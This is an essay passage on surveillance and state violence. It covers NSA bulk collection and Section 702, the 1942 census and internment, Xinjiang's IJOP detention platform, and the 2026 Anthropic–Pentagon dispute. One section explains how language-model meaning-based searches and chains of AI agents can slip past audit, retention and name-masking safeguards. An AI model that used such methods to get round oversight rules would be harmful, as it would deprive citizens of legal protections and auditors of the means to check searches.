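The difference between democracies and other governments shrinks or disappears when the victims are enemy civilians in a war. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied every war between states from 1900 to 2003 for *Covenants without the Sword* (2006). They found no evidence that a state's type of government, or its signature on the treaties that protect civilians, explained how many civilians it deliberately killed. States killed more when they fought long wars of attrition, fought guerrillas, or had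 expansive aims. In such wars, leaders thought attacks on civilians would force an early surrender or damage the enemy's production.

Alexander Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), found that democracies were at least as likely as other states to target civilians, and more likely in wars of attrition. He thinks leaders who face elections are especially anxious to limit their own side's casualties, and that bombing or starving a population can look like an easy way to do so. The decision to burn Tokyo fits this explanation well, as does Britain's food blockade of Germany in the First World War.

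The two studies reach different conclusions about whether elections make governments more likely to kill civilians in war. The evidence is too thin to settle the question, because democracies have fought few long wars of attrition and much of the evidence comes from the two world wars. Neither study supports Rummel's belief that democracy restrains governments abroad as it does at home.

Democracies have still killed fewer people abroad in total than dictatorships have. Rummel estimates that Japan's government murdered 5.9 million people during the Second World War and that Allied bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. A democracy may be as ready as a dictatorship to bomb a city to win a war, but no democracy in the twentieth century tried to exterminate a foreign people as Germany did.

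A democracy's own citizens therefore have much better protection than its subjects abroad or the people it fights. Obedient AI could weaken even the limited protection that foreigners have. If machines had run the Kenyan camps, nobody like Fletcher would have been there to speak out, and Castle would have had to rely on the detainees' own testimony.

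## American bulk surveillance after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government used secret powers on its own voters, whereas the victims in Kenya, Tokyo and Indonesia had no vote in the countries that killed them or helped their killers. For 14 years the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. As far as anyone knows, the programme killed nobody. Its history is mainly useful for showing how long a democracy took to correct an abuse that its voters could not see.

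### The telephone-records programme

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to listen to some international calls without a warrant, and to collect records of telephone calls and internet messages in bulk. A call record gives the two numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not what anyone said. Bush renewed the authorisation every month or two. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) normally required agencies to get an order from a secret court before they wiretapped anyone in the United States. Congress passed the law in 1978 after learning that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents, as Goitein (2026) recalled in testimony. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Bush administration found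 FISA's procedures too burdensome and relied on other legal theories.

In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify the programme as lawful. White House officials went to the hospital bed of the attorney general, John Ashcroft, who also refused. Bush renewed the programme without their approval, then gave way when Comey and the head of the FBI prepared to resign. The dispute was mainly about internet records, which the NSA stopped collecting in bulk for a few months, until the secret court approved a new version. The NSA never stopped collecting telephone records. USA Today later reported that Qwest, a telephone company, had declined to hand over its customers' records because its lawyers doubted that doing so was legal, while its larger rivals cooperated.

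In May 2006 the newspaper published that story, which described a vast database of domestic calls. The government did not confirm it. Two weeks later the secret court began authorising the programme in place of the president.

### How "relevant" came to mean everything

The court acted under section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in October 2001. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. The government's argument for collecting everybody's records had four steps.

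1. Terrorists use telephones, so some call records are relevant to terrorism investigations.
2. Nobody knows in advance which ones.
3. Analysts can find them only by searching a complete collection.
4. Therefore the complete collection is relevant.

The same argument would cover bank records, hospital records or any other records in which a terrorist might appear. But the court heard only from the government and renewed the orders about every 90 days. Until August 2013, no judge had written a full opinion explaining why section 215 allowed the telephone programme.

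The court did restrict searches. An analyst had to start from a number that he had a reasonable, stated suspicion of linking to a terrorist group, but he could then follow the calls outwards in three steps, or "hops". If every number is in contact with *c* others that the search has not yet reached,

numbers added at the third hop = *c* × *c* × *c*

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, gave an example in which each phone number has 75 new contacts. Following those contacts three steps out from one number brings in over 420,000 numbers. The NSA started from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012. At that rate, its searches could have reached about 126 million numbers if none overlapped, though in practice many would have.

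The NSA did not keep to even these limits. Early in 2009 the government told the court that the agency had been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. For almost three years the court had relied on the government's inaccurate description of what it was doing. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He imposed tighter controls for some months, but the collection continued.

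### The leak and the correction

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", adding that it did not do so wittingly. Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules stopped him from saying why. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large cache of the agency's documents. On 5 June *The Guardian* published a court order that required part of the telephone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day.

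The leaked order also gave opponents evidence they could use in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone was spying on them. The American Civil Liberties Union could prove that its records were being collected, because it was a customer of the Verizon company named in the order. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in its favour, holding that "relevant" records could not mean everyone's records and that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges did not decide whether the programme was also unconstitutional.

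In January 2014 the oversight board reported that it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali armed group but was not planning an attack. The board concluded by three votes to two that the programme was illegal and should end. The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and that the programme could be worth keeping even if it had not yet stopped a plot.

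Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015. Under the act, the telephone companies kept the records, the NSA needed a court order for each search, and searches could go only two hops. Bulk collection ended on 29 November 2015, just over 14 years after Bush's first order and two and a half years after the leak. The NSA shut down the narrower replacement in 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to, and Congress let section 215 expire in March 2020.

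President Obama said in August 2013 that the country would have reached the same point without Snowden, through an orderly review. The earlier record makes that hard to believe. Justice Department lawyers, a newspaper and the court had all found serious problems between 2004 and 2009, and Congress had renewed section 215 twice since. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass on to newly elected members a letter in which the Justice Department explained the programme. A dictatorship has no equivalent of the judges, legislators and oversight board that eventually made the correction, but they did not stop the programme until Snowden, a contractor, broke the law by revealing it.

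In August 2013, after Snowden's leaks, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said that the agency would cut its system administrators, the kind of job Snowden had held, by about 90 per cent and automate their work. This would leave fewer people who could take the agency's files to a newspaper.

### Section 702 and the searches for Americans

Section 702 of FISA grew out of the other half of Bush's programme, which intercepted the content of people's communications. *The New York Times* revealed the interception in 2005, and the administration then asked the secret court to approve it. By May 2007 the court required a separate order for each target. Congress replaced that requirement with a looser system, at first temporarily and then through section 702 in 2008.

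Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies have collected. The court approves the rules, but not the targets. An NSA analyst picks the telephone number or email address of a foreigner who appears to be abroad and is likely to have useful information. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how the NSA copies messages from the cables that carry internet traffic across the United States, or the government makes a company such as Google hand over what it has stored. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the intelligence director's office (ODNI) counts 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024.

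Surveillance under Section 702 is not bulk collection, because each search begins with a particular foreigner. But the database also includes messages from anyone who writes to that foreigner, including Americans, and the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans that is. The FBI can then search the database for an American by name, without a warrant.

The FBI has often broken its own rules on these searches. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, agents made baseless searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An FBI analyst had suspected foreign influence on that campaign, but the court learned that only eight of the names and other identifiers had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search. Klein (2026), defending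 the law before a Senate committee, testified that nobody had documented a case of intentional abuse in nearly two decades. That may be true of the agents' motives, but almost all the donor searches were still unjustified.

The official figures have improved enormously. FBI searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. In 2024 Congress required agents to record a reason for each search and to get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has boasted that more than 99 per cent of searches now comply, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

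These figures are probably incomplete. In August 2024 Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a filtering tool that let agents pick out Americans' messages, and that nobody was counting or auditing its use as searches. They had it switched off early in 2025. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the court's latest ruling, on 17 March 2026, raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The ruling is still secret, so the public has again learned of a problem the court found only through a leak, this time from journalists' unnamed sources.

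Section 702 is much easier to defend than the telephone programme was. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. The figure does not show how much of that information was available elsewhere, but no one made a comparable claim for the telephone records.

### The law in late 2026

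Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since Congress passed it. The House had voted by 235 to 191 in April to extend it until 2029, but the Senate refused by 52 votes to 47 to take up the bill, and a last attempt failed in the House the day before the deadline. The lapse has changed little. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, orders already in force continue until they expire, companies must still obey them, and the court can hold a company in contempt if it does not. The orders from March 2026 run until 17 March 2027. In November the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

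The attorney general, the head of the CIA and Clayton nevertheless asked Congress to renew the law before January, when Democrats take control. According to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), the new Congress will probably demand stronger warrant rules. Supporters of renewal want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate vote on warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Congress had not restored the law by early December. A federal court in New York has already held that searching the database for an American requires a warrant, but the FBI's general practice has not changed. A warrant rule would protect Americans but not foreigners who use American email services. Those foreigners cannot vote for Congress, just as the Kikuyu could not vote for the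 House of Commons.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target works for a foreign power. An executive order may offer a way round that requirement. In June 2026 the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to draft one, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Bush's programme began similarly, with a presidential order in place of a statute.

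A president already has a broad power of this kind outside the United States. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, lets agencies collect communications abroad in bulk without involving a court. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes a programme under the order that recorded almost every mobile telephone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

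### What language models change

The rules on searches are based on the assumption that somebody types a name. An ordinary database keeps a list of every word and the messages that contain it. An analyst who types a person's email address gets the messages that contain it, and the system records the search term so an auditor can check it later.

A language model can search by meaning instead. It turns each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the analyst's question, *q*, and compares the question with each message, *d*:

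similarity = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line adjusts for their lengths as vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4), a message at (4, 3) scores 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, and a message at (4, −3) scores 0. An analyst could ask who is organising a protest and find a message that reads only "bring the banners at six". He has not typed any American's name, so the rule that protects Americans from searches may never apply, and an auditor has no search term to question.

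*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers from heavily censored documents that the NSA and CIA probably use tools like this. It proposes that courts judge automated searches first by whether a human can observe the results. That test would work for a search engine but would be harder to apply to a chain of AI agents in which one program finds a name and the next opens a tax audit.

A Just Security article, also from the Brennan Center's side of the debate, finds the same weakness in two other rules. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed messages after five years unless an official certifies that they have intelligence value. A model could write millions of justifications for keeping messages, and the official would have little choice but to approve or reject them in bulk. Intelligence reports also replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants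 the name must make a recorded request. A model with access to enough other reports may be able to identify USP1 without one.

Cost used to limit surveillance too. Suppose that each of the 349,823 targets sends or receives 100 messages a day, with 200 tokens in each. At 20 seconds a message, reading them all would take about 24,000 analysts working eight-hour days. A model could read them for about $700 a day at 10 cents per million tokens, the price Dwarkesh Patel assumed for watching cameras. The number of messages is invented, but even with a hundred times as many, the model would cost about $70,000 a day.

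Models can read text without understanding it, and they make confident mistakes. An agency can check whether a model identified a military base correctly, but if the model labels someone a future terrorist and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether it was wrong or something else prevented the attack. An innocent person labeled this way cannot point to any event that would clear him.

AI could also help the auditors, since a model could review all 7,413 of the FBI's recorded searches in minutes. That review would have missed the filtering tool, because the FBI did not count what the tool did as a search. The FBI had enough auditors for the searches it did count.

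### The census and the camps, 1942

In 1942 the American government used data collected for a harmless purpose to help imprison its own citizens. The 1940 census had recorded everyone's race, and the law required the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the bureau published its first count of people of Japanese descent, and it soon published counts for cities and counties. In February 1942 President Roosevelt gave the army power to remove anyone it chose from military zones. The bureau sent a statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to help the army on the west coast, and gave the army the number of Japanese Americans on each city block.

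The army moved about 120,000 people to inland camps, and two-thirds of them were American citizens. Guards shot several prisoners dead, though the government did not set out to kill them. The last camp closed in 1946, and in 1988 Congress apologised and granted each survivor $20,000.

The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reconstructed the Census Bureau's role from archives. The block counts contained no names, so they did not breach the confidentiality rule, but a soldier who knew how many Japanese Americans lived on a block could find them without their names. The label "USP1" has a similar defect. Congress then suspended the rule for the duration of the war, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Seltzer and Anderson did not find proof of this disclosure until 2007, seven years after the bureau's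 director had apologised for its part in the internment.

The census tables probably made the removal faster and more thorough, but the army could have managed without them. It put up notices ordering people of Japanese descent to report, and nearly all of them did. The government also had census figures for Hawaii, where more than a third of the population was of Japanese descent. It interned fewer than 2,000 of these residents because the islands' economy could not run without their labour.

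### Emergency powers and repression

Roosevelt and Bush both acted in an emergency, which is when governments most often gain powers of this kind. About nine in ten constitutions provide for a state of emergency, but they differ in how easily a government can declare one and in what it may then do. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that, in earthquakes, floods and storms of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. They had expected stronger powers to help governments save lives. Basic rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power.

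Their research on terrorism also links states of emergency with more repression. These are correlations, and a government that faces worse violence may be more likely both to declare an emergency and to repress people. The United States also fits this research poorly, because its constitution has no general emergency clause. Its presidents act under ordinary statutes and their own claims of authority, and every president since 2001 has renewed the national emergency that Bush declared that September.

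Some of Rummel's conditions for mass killing were present in 2001. The government had an excuse, and for years few people outside it could check what the NSA was doing. But courts, elections and newspapers still worked, and the telephone programme gave officials information rather than control over anybody. The programme would have been more dangerous under a government that wanted to round people up, as the army did to Japanese Americans in 1942 with much cruder data.

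In 2014, Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, was asked how much such records, known as metadata, could reveal. "We kill people based on metadata," he said, but added that the government did not do so with the records of Americans' calls. He was talking about foreigners abroad, where American drone strikes had by then killed thousands of people.

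## Predictive policing and mass detention in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region of western China, the authorities chose people for detention camps partly by using records like those the NSA had collected. Xinjiang has about 26 million people, of whom about 45 per cent are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and 42 per cent belong to China's Han majority.

After deadly riots in 2009 and a series of attacks on civilians, the government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign in May 2014 against terrorism, which it linked to separatism and religious extremism. Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016 and greatly expanded its police force. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 advertised security jobs in his first year. His officials also relied on a computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP).

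### What the platform collected

A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that police and other officials used to communicate with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. The researchers never logged in or connected to the servers, so they could see the tasks the app gave officials but not how the central computers chose people.

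The platform drew on street cameras, some with facial recognition, and on checkpoints where people swiped identity cards. Some checkpoints also recorded the identifying codes of people's phones without telling them. Petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel companies supplied more records. Officials collected other details during compulsory home visits, including a person's blood type, height and the colour of their car. The platform filed all of this under the person's national identity number.

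The app listed 36 types of person for special attention, including people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, had more children than the law allowed, had given up their smartphone or seldom used their front door. It also treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Officials had to investigate the relatives of anyone who had taken out a new phone number.

The known rules were simple. For example, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, the platform prompted an official to find out why. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to work through rules like this and might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed. The organization could not tell how much the central computers used more advanced methods.

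### From a flag to a camp

The path from the platform to a camp had four steps.

1. The platform noticed something irregular and sent an official an "investigative mission".
2. The official questioned the person or their relatives, often searched a phone, and chose an explanation from a menu. For high electricity use, the choices included new appliances, renovation, being a farmer and "no explanation".
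3. The official recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.
4. Police and other officials decided whether to detain the person, and where.

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published leaked Chinese documents that included a manual for running the camps and four bulletins about the platform. An expert in authenticating classified Chinese papers told ICIJ that the documents followed the official templates exactly. The figures below come from ICIJ's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), which reports one week's results, from 19 to 25 June 2017, for four mainly Uyghur prefectures in southern Xinjiang.

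| What happened to the 24,412 people flagged | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Officials sent almost two-thirds of the flagged people to camps. The government says it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019, fewer than the number of people sent to camps from these four prefectures in that one week. At that rate, the camps would have taken in a million people in about 15 months, although nobody knows whether the week was typical.

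The bulletin reported as problems that some people on the list were dead or had moved away, and that public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, wrote on the document that local leaders should step up their checks.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures, and shows what could lead the platform to flag someone. It had flagged one woman, identified as Ms. T, for links to "sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Researchers called the number and reached her sister. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, but accused none of those people of violence or of plotting it. Most of them were relatives of someone else under suspicion.

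### What the software did and what officials did

The platform gathered records, matched them against rules and sent out the names of those who matched. People wrote the rules and decided whom to detain. Chinese law requires a prosecutor or a court to approve an arrest, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in sending people to the camps.

Officials also detained people without much help from the software. One told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the police had begun with people who spread terrorist videos or joined riots. The authorities then set arrest quotas for every locality, and officials picked up drunkards, idlers and people who argued with neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Rummel described Soviet and Chinese authorities who killed by quota in much the same way. They did so without computers, and officials in Xinjiang might also have filled the camps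 without them.

The platform probably mattered more for finding people whose offences neighbours could not see, such as making a phone call or using an app, and for controlling people after their release. Alim, a former detainee, told Human Rights Watch that he set off an alarm when he entered a shopping centre a week after the police released him. The police advised him to stay away from public places.

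The app also monitored the officials, scoring their work and recording their location whenever they sent in a report. Some still cheated. The official interviewed in 2019 described asking villagers leading questions, such as whether they had been in the fields all week, and filling in the form as soon as they said yes. He wasn't sure whether his colleagues did this out of conscience or exhaustion.

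Open resistance was dangerous. According to party documents leaked to *The New York Times* in 2019, Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, built camps as ordered but then quietly released more than 7,000 inmates. The party removed and prosecuted him. His case shows how a ruler's dependence on cooperation can protect people even in a state with this much surveillance. If the platform had checked its own alerts and sent them to machine guards, no one could have released inmates as Wang did or asked the leading questions.

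### Detention, birth control and abuse

The documented harms in Xinjiang are mass detention, coercive birth control and abuse in custody. Former detainees have described deaths in the camps, but nobody has a reliable count, and there is no good evidence of organised mass killing.

The usual estimate is that the camps held up to a million of the region's roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The campaign group Chinese Human Rights Defenders produced one early version from a small sample. Residents of eight southern villages told it that at least a tenth of the inhabitants were in detention, and it applied that rate more widely. LiCAS News' *Big data program in China targets Xinjiang's Muslims* gives a higher figure of up to 1.8 million since early 2017, without naming a source. The two figures would be about 8 and 14 per cent of the region's Turkic Muslims.

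The UN human rights office would not endorse an exact number of detainees. Its assessment, OHCHR (2022), draws on official Chinese documents, satellite images, leaked files that it judged likely to be authentic, and 40 interviews. It concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention had taken place at least from 2017 to 2019, and that the treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". Two-thirds of the 26 former detainees it interviewed described torture or other ill-treatment, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. The witnesses were few and nearly all had left the country, so the consistency of their accounts matters more than the proportion, which is weak evidence of how common torture was.

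The evidence on births comes mostly from the government's own statistics. Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. In 2018 doctors there performed about 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. *State Violence in Xinjiang*, a report from Sheffield Hallam University, links the fall in births to forced birth control and to the detention of women with "too many children". The Aksu list also includes having too many children as a reason for detention.

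China denies all of this. It describes the camps as vocational training centres for people who had committed minor offences, and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. It credits the campaign with ending terrorist attacks in the region since 2016. In a 131-page reply to the UN, it accused the office of exceeding its mandate and said the assessment "wantonly smears and slanders China", as WorldECR (2022) reported. It says births fell because it began applying the same family-planning limits to every ethnic group. Those limits might explain part of the fall, but not why doctors sterilised people at more than seven times the national rate.

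The absence of attacks is the strongest part of China's case, since the violence before 2016 was real. But the years without attacks also brought tens of thousands of new police and strict border controls, so their absence does not show that the camps were needed. Not all the detainees went home. Xinjiang's courts sentenced more than 200,000 people to criminal punishment in 2017 and 2018, far more than in earlier years.

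In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17 not to debate the assessment.

### The dispute over the word genocide

The American government has called China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide since January 2021, and the British, Canadian and French parliaments have also called it genocide. The UN assessment does not use the word, as Al Jazeera's *Potential 'crimes against humanity' in China's Xinjiang, UN says* reports.

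Genocide under the 1948 convention does not require mass killing, because the convention's list of genocidal acts also includes measures intended to prevent births within a group. In December 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London chaired by the barrister Geoffrey Nice, found that China had committed genocide on that ground alone. The tribunal said it had seen no evidence of mass killing.

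The argument over genocide is about intent, since a government might suppress births to control a minority without wanting to destroy it. US State Department lawyers reportedly thought there was enough evidence of crimes against humanity but not of genocide. The Chinese government points out that the Uyghur population grew from about 10 million in 2010 to 11.6 million in 2020, but most of that growth came before the birth rate collapsed.

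A crime against humanity requires proof of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, but not of the intent to destroy a group that defines genocide. In Xinjiang, the evidence of such an attack is much stronger than the evidence of that intent. The state detained perhaps a million people there, but so few deaths are documented that the case would barely appear in the tables showing that governments have killed more people than private killers have.

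### Errors and fear

Governments that try to predict disloyalty face a statistical problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that dissidents are so rare that even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. Let *p* be the share of real opponents in the population, *s* the share of them that the system catches, and *f* the share of innocent people that it flags by mistake. Then

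share of flagged people who are real opponents = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Anastasopoulos and Lian give an example in which one person in 10,000 is a threat and the system is 99 per cent accurate. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 opponents and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so only about 1 per cent of those flagged would be real opponents. If the ruler raises the threshold to spare the innocent, more opponents escape. They call this trade-off the "calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

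They overstate the point a little. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, about half the people it flagged would be real opponents. But their second argument is harder to answer with better software. People who know the state is watching change their behaviour, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. A model trained on such records learns how frightened people act and how nervous officials fill in forms, so it may rate people as loyal when they are only afraid.

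Local officials can also use a system for their own purposes. In 2022, savers in Henan province, in central China, who planned to protest over frozen bank deposits found that their Covid health codes had turned red, which stopped them from travelling.

The dilemma restrains only a government that suffers for its mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that false alarms provoke a backlash, and cite the protests of November 2022 that preceded the end of China's Covid controls. Those controls affected the Han majority, whereas in Xinjiang the authorities could detain thousands of harmless people a week from a minority with few defenders elsewhere in the country. The platform did not need to be accurate, because the officials using it made little effort to separate the guilty from the innocent.

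Newer AI would relieve the shortage of people to read and check, which the platform did not solve. Chinese censors once needed thousands of moderators to catch jokes and disguised phrases that word filters missed. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that neural networks now do most of this work, while humans judge the hardest political cases. Russia is much further behind. By May 2026 it had connected only about 7 per cent of its 15 million cameras to AI, and a contractor had failed to deliver a system for its security service to monitor the media and forecast protests.

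### Whether surveillance replaces killing

Butcher and colleagues suggested that states with capable security services have less need for mass killing. Xinjiang seems to fit, since the state broke up a whole society's religious and family life without a massacre on the scale of earlier Communist campaigns. But nobody knows what the state would have done without the platform. It had used lethal force in Xinjiang before, in clashes that killed dozens of people at a time, and there is no known plan for mass killing that surveillance replaced.

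Research on the rest of China shows that surveillance makes repression more selective. The political scientist Xu Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), argues that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to keep everybody content, such as by providing schools and clinics. A ruler who can tell them apart can spend less on the public and arrest the opponents. Xu tested this using the spread of a national police database project, the Golden Shield, across Chinese counties. He did not study killing, but he found that local governments spent more on security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods once the project reached them.

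*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) matched records of local unrest in China with police purchases of facial recognition and found that purchases rose after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protest, the economists used the weather, because people protest more on fine days whatever the police have bought. Fine weather led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. Fewer crowds mean fewer occasions for soldiers to open fire, so the result is compatible with surveillance saving lives. But nothing suggests that people's grievances had gone.

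Other studies find that surveillance and violence occur together. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared dictatorships around the world and found that those that increased digital repression faced fewer protests but also tended to torture and kill more of their opponents. This is a correlation, and a frightened regime may increase every form of repression, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if surveillance replaced violence.

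In *Repression Technology* (2020), Anita Gohdes studied killings by the Syrian government during the civil war. The government singled out a larger share of its victims where it left the internet running, and killed more indiscriminately where it cut access. Online information seems to have helped it choose whom to kill.

Iran is the clearest recent case of surveillance failing to replace force. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women not wearing the headscarf. Many women ignored them, and in January 2026 huge crowds protested in every province. Cameras can identify a single woman on a street, but they are little use against a crowd that no longer fears them. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by shooting people, and that the dead may have exceeded 30,000, though other counts are far lower.

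Records can also make killing easier when a new ruler takes them over. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept a thorough population register that included religion. The officials who built it had no thought of murder, but the German occupiers used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of the country's Jews died, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give other reasons for the difference too, such as the type of occupation government and the lack of places to hide.

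Surveillance therefore seems to reduce killing mainly when a government wants obedience and can get it through fear and arrests. It reduces killing much less when the government is close to losing power, as in Iran, and it makes killing easier when the government wants people dead. China's rulers have so far wanted Uyghurs to be obedient and fewer in number. The European Union now bans some predictive policing, but no court or legislature in China has stopped the police from keeping a file on every household in Xinjiang. A future leadership with other aims would inherit those files.

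## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The police in Xinjiang got their platform from a state-owned contractor, but the American military buys its most advanced AI from private companies. In early 2026 one of them, Anthropic, insisted on keeping two limits on what the military could do with its models. The government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor.

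### The two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. They later got their own version, with looser terms of use than ordinary customers have. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that work without human control. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

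That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's later lawsuit in San Francisco, recounts the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that in mass surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its users intended. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

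On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which is meant to keep out suppliers who might sabotage military systems or spy through them. He also barred companies that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon formally applied the label under two separate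 laws. By then the United States was at war with Iran, and the military was still using Anthropic's models to support its operations, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, not "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The Pentagon also said it did not want to do what Anthropic feared. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports.

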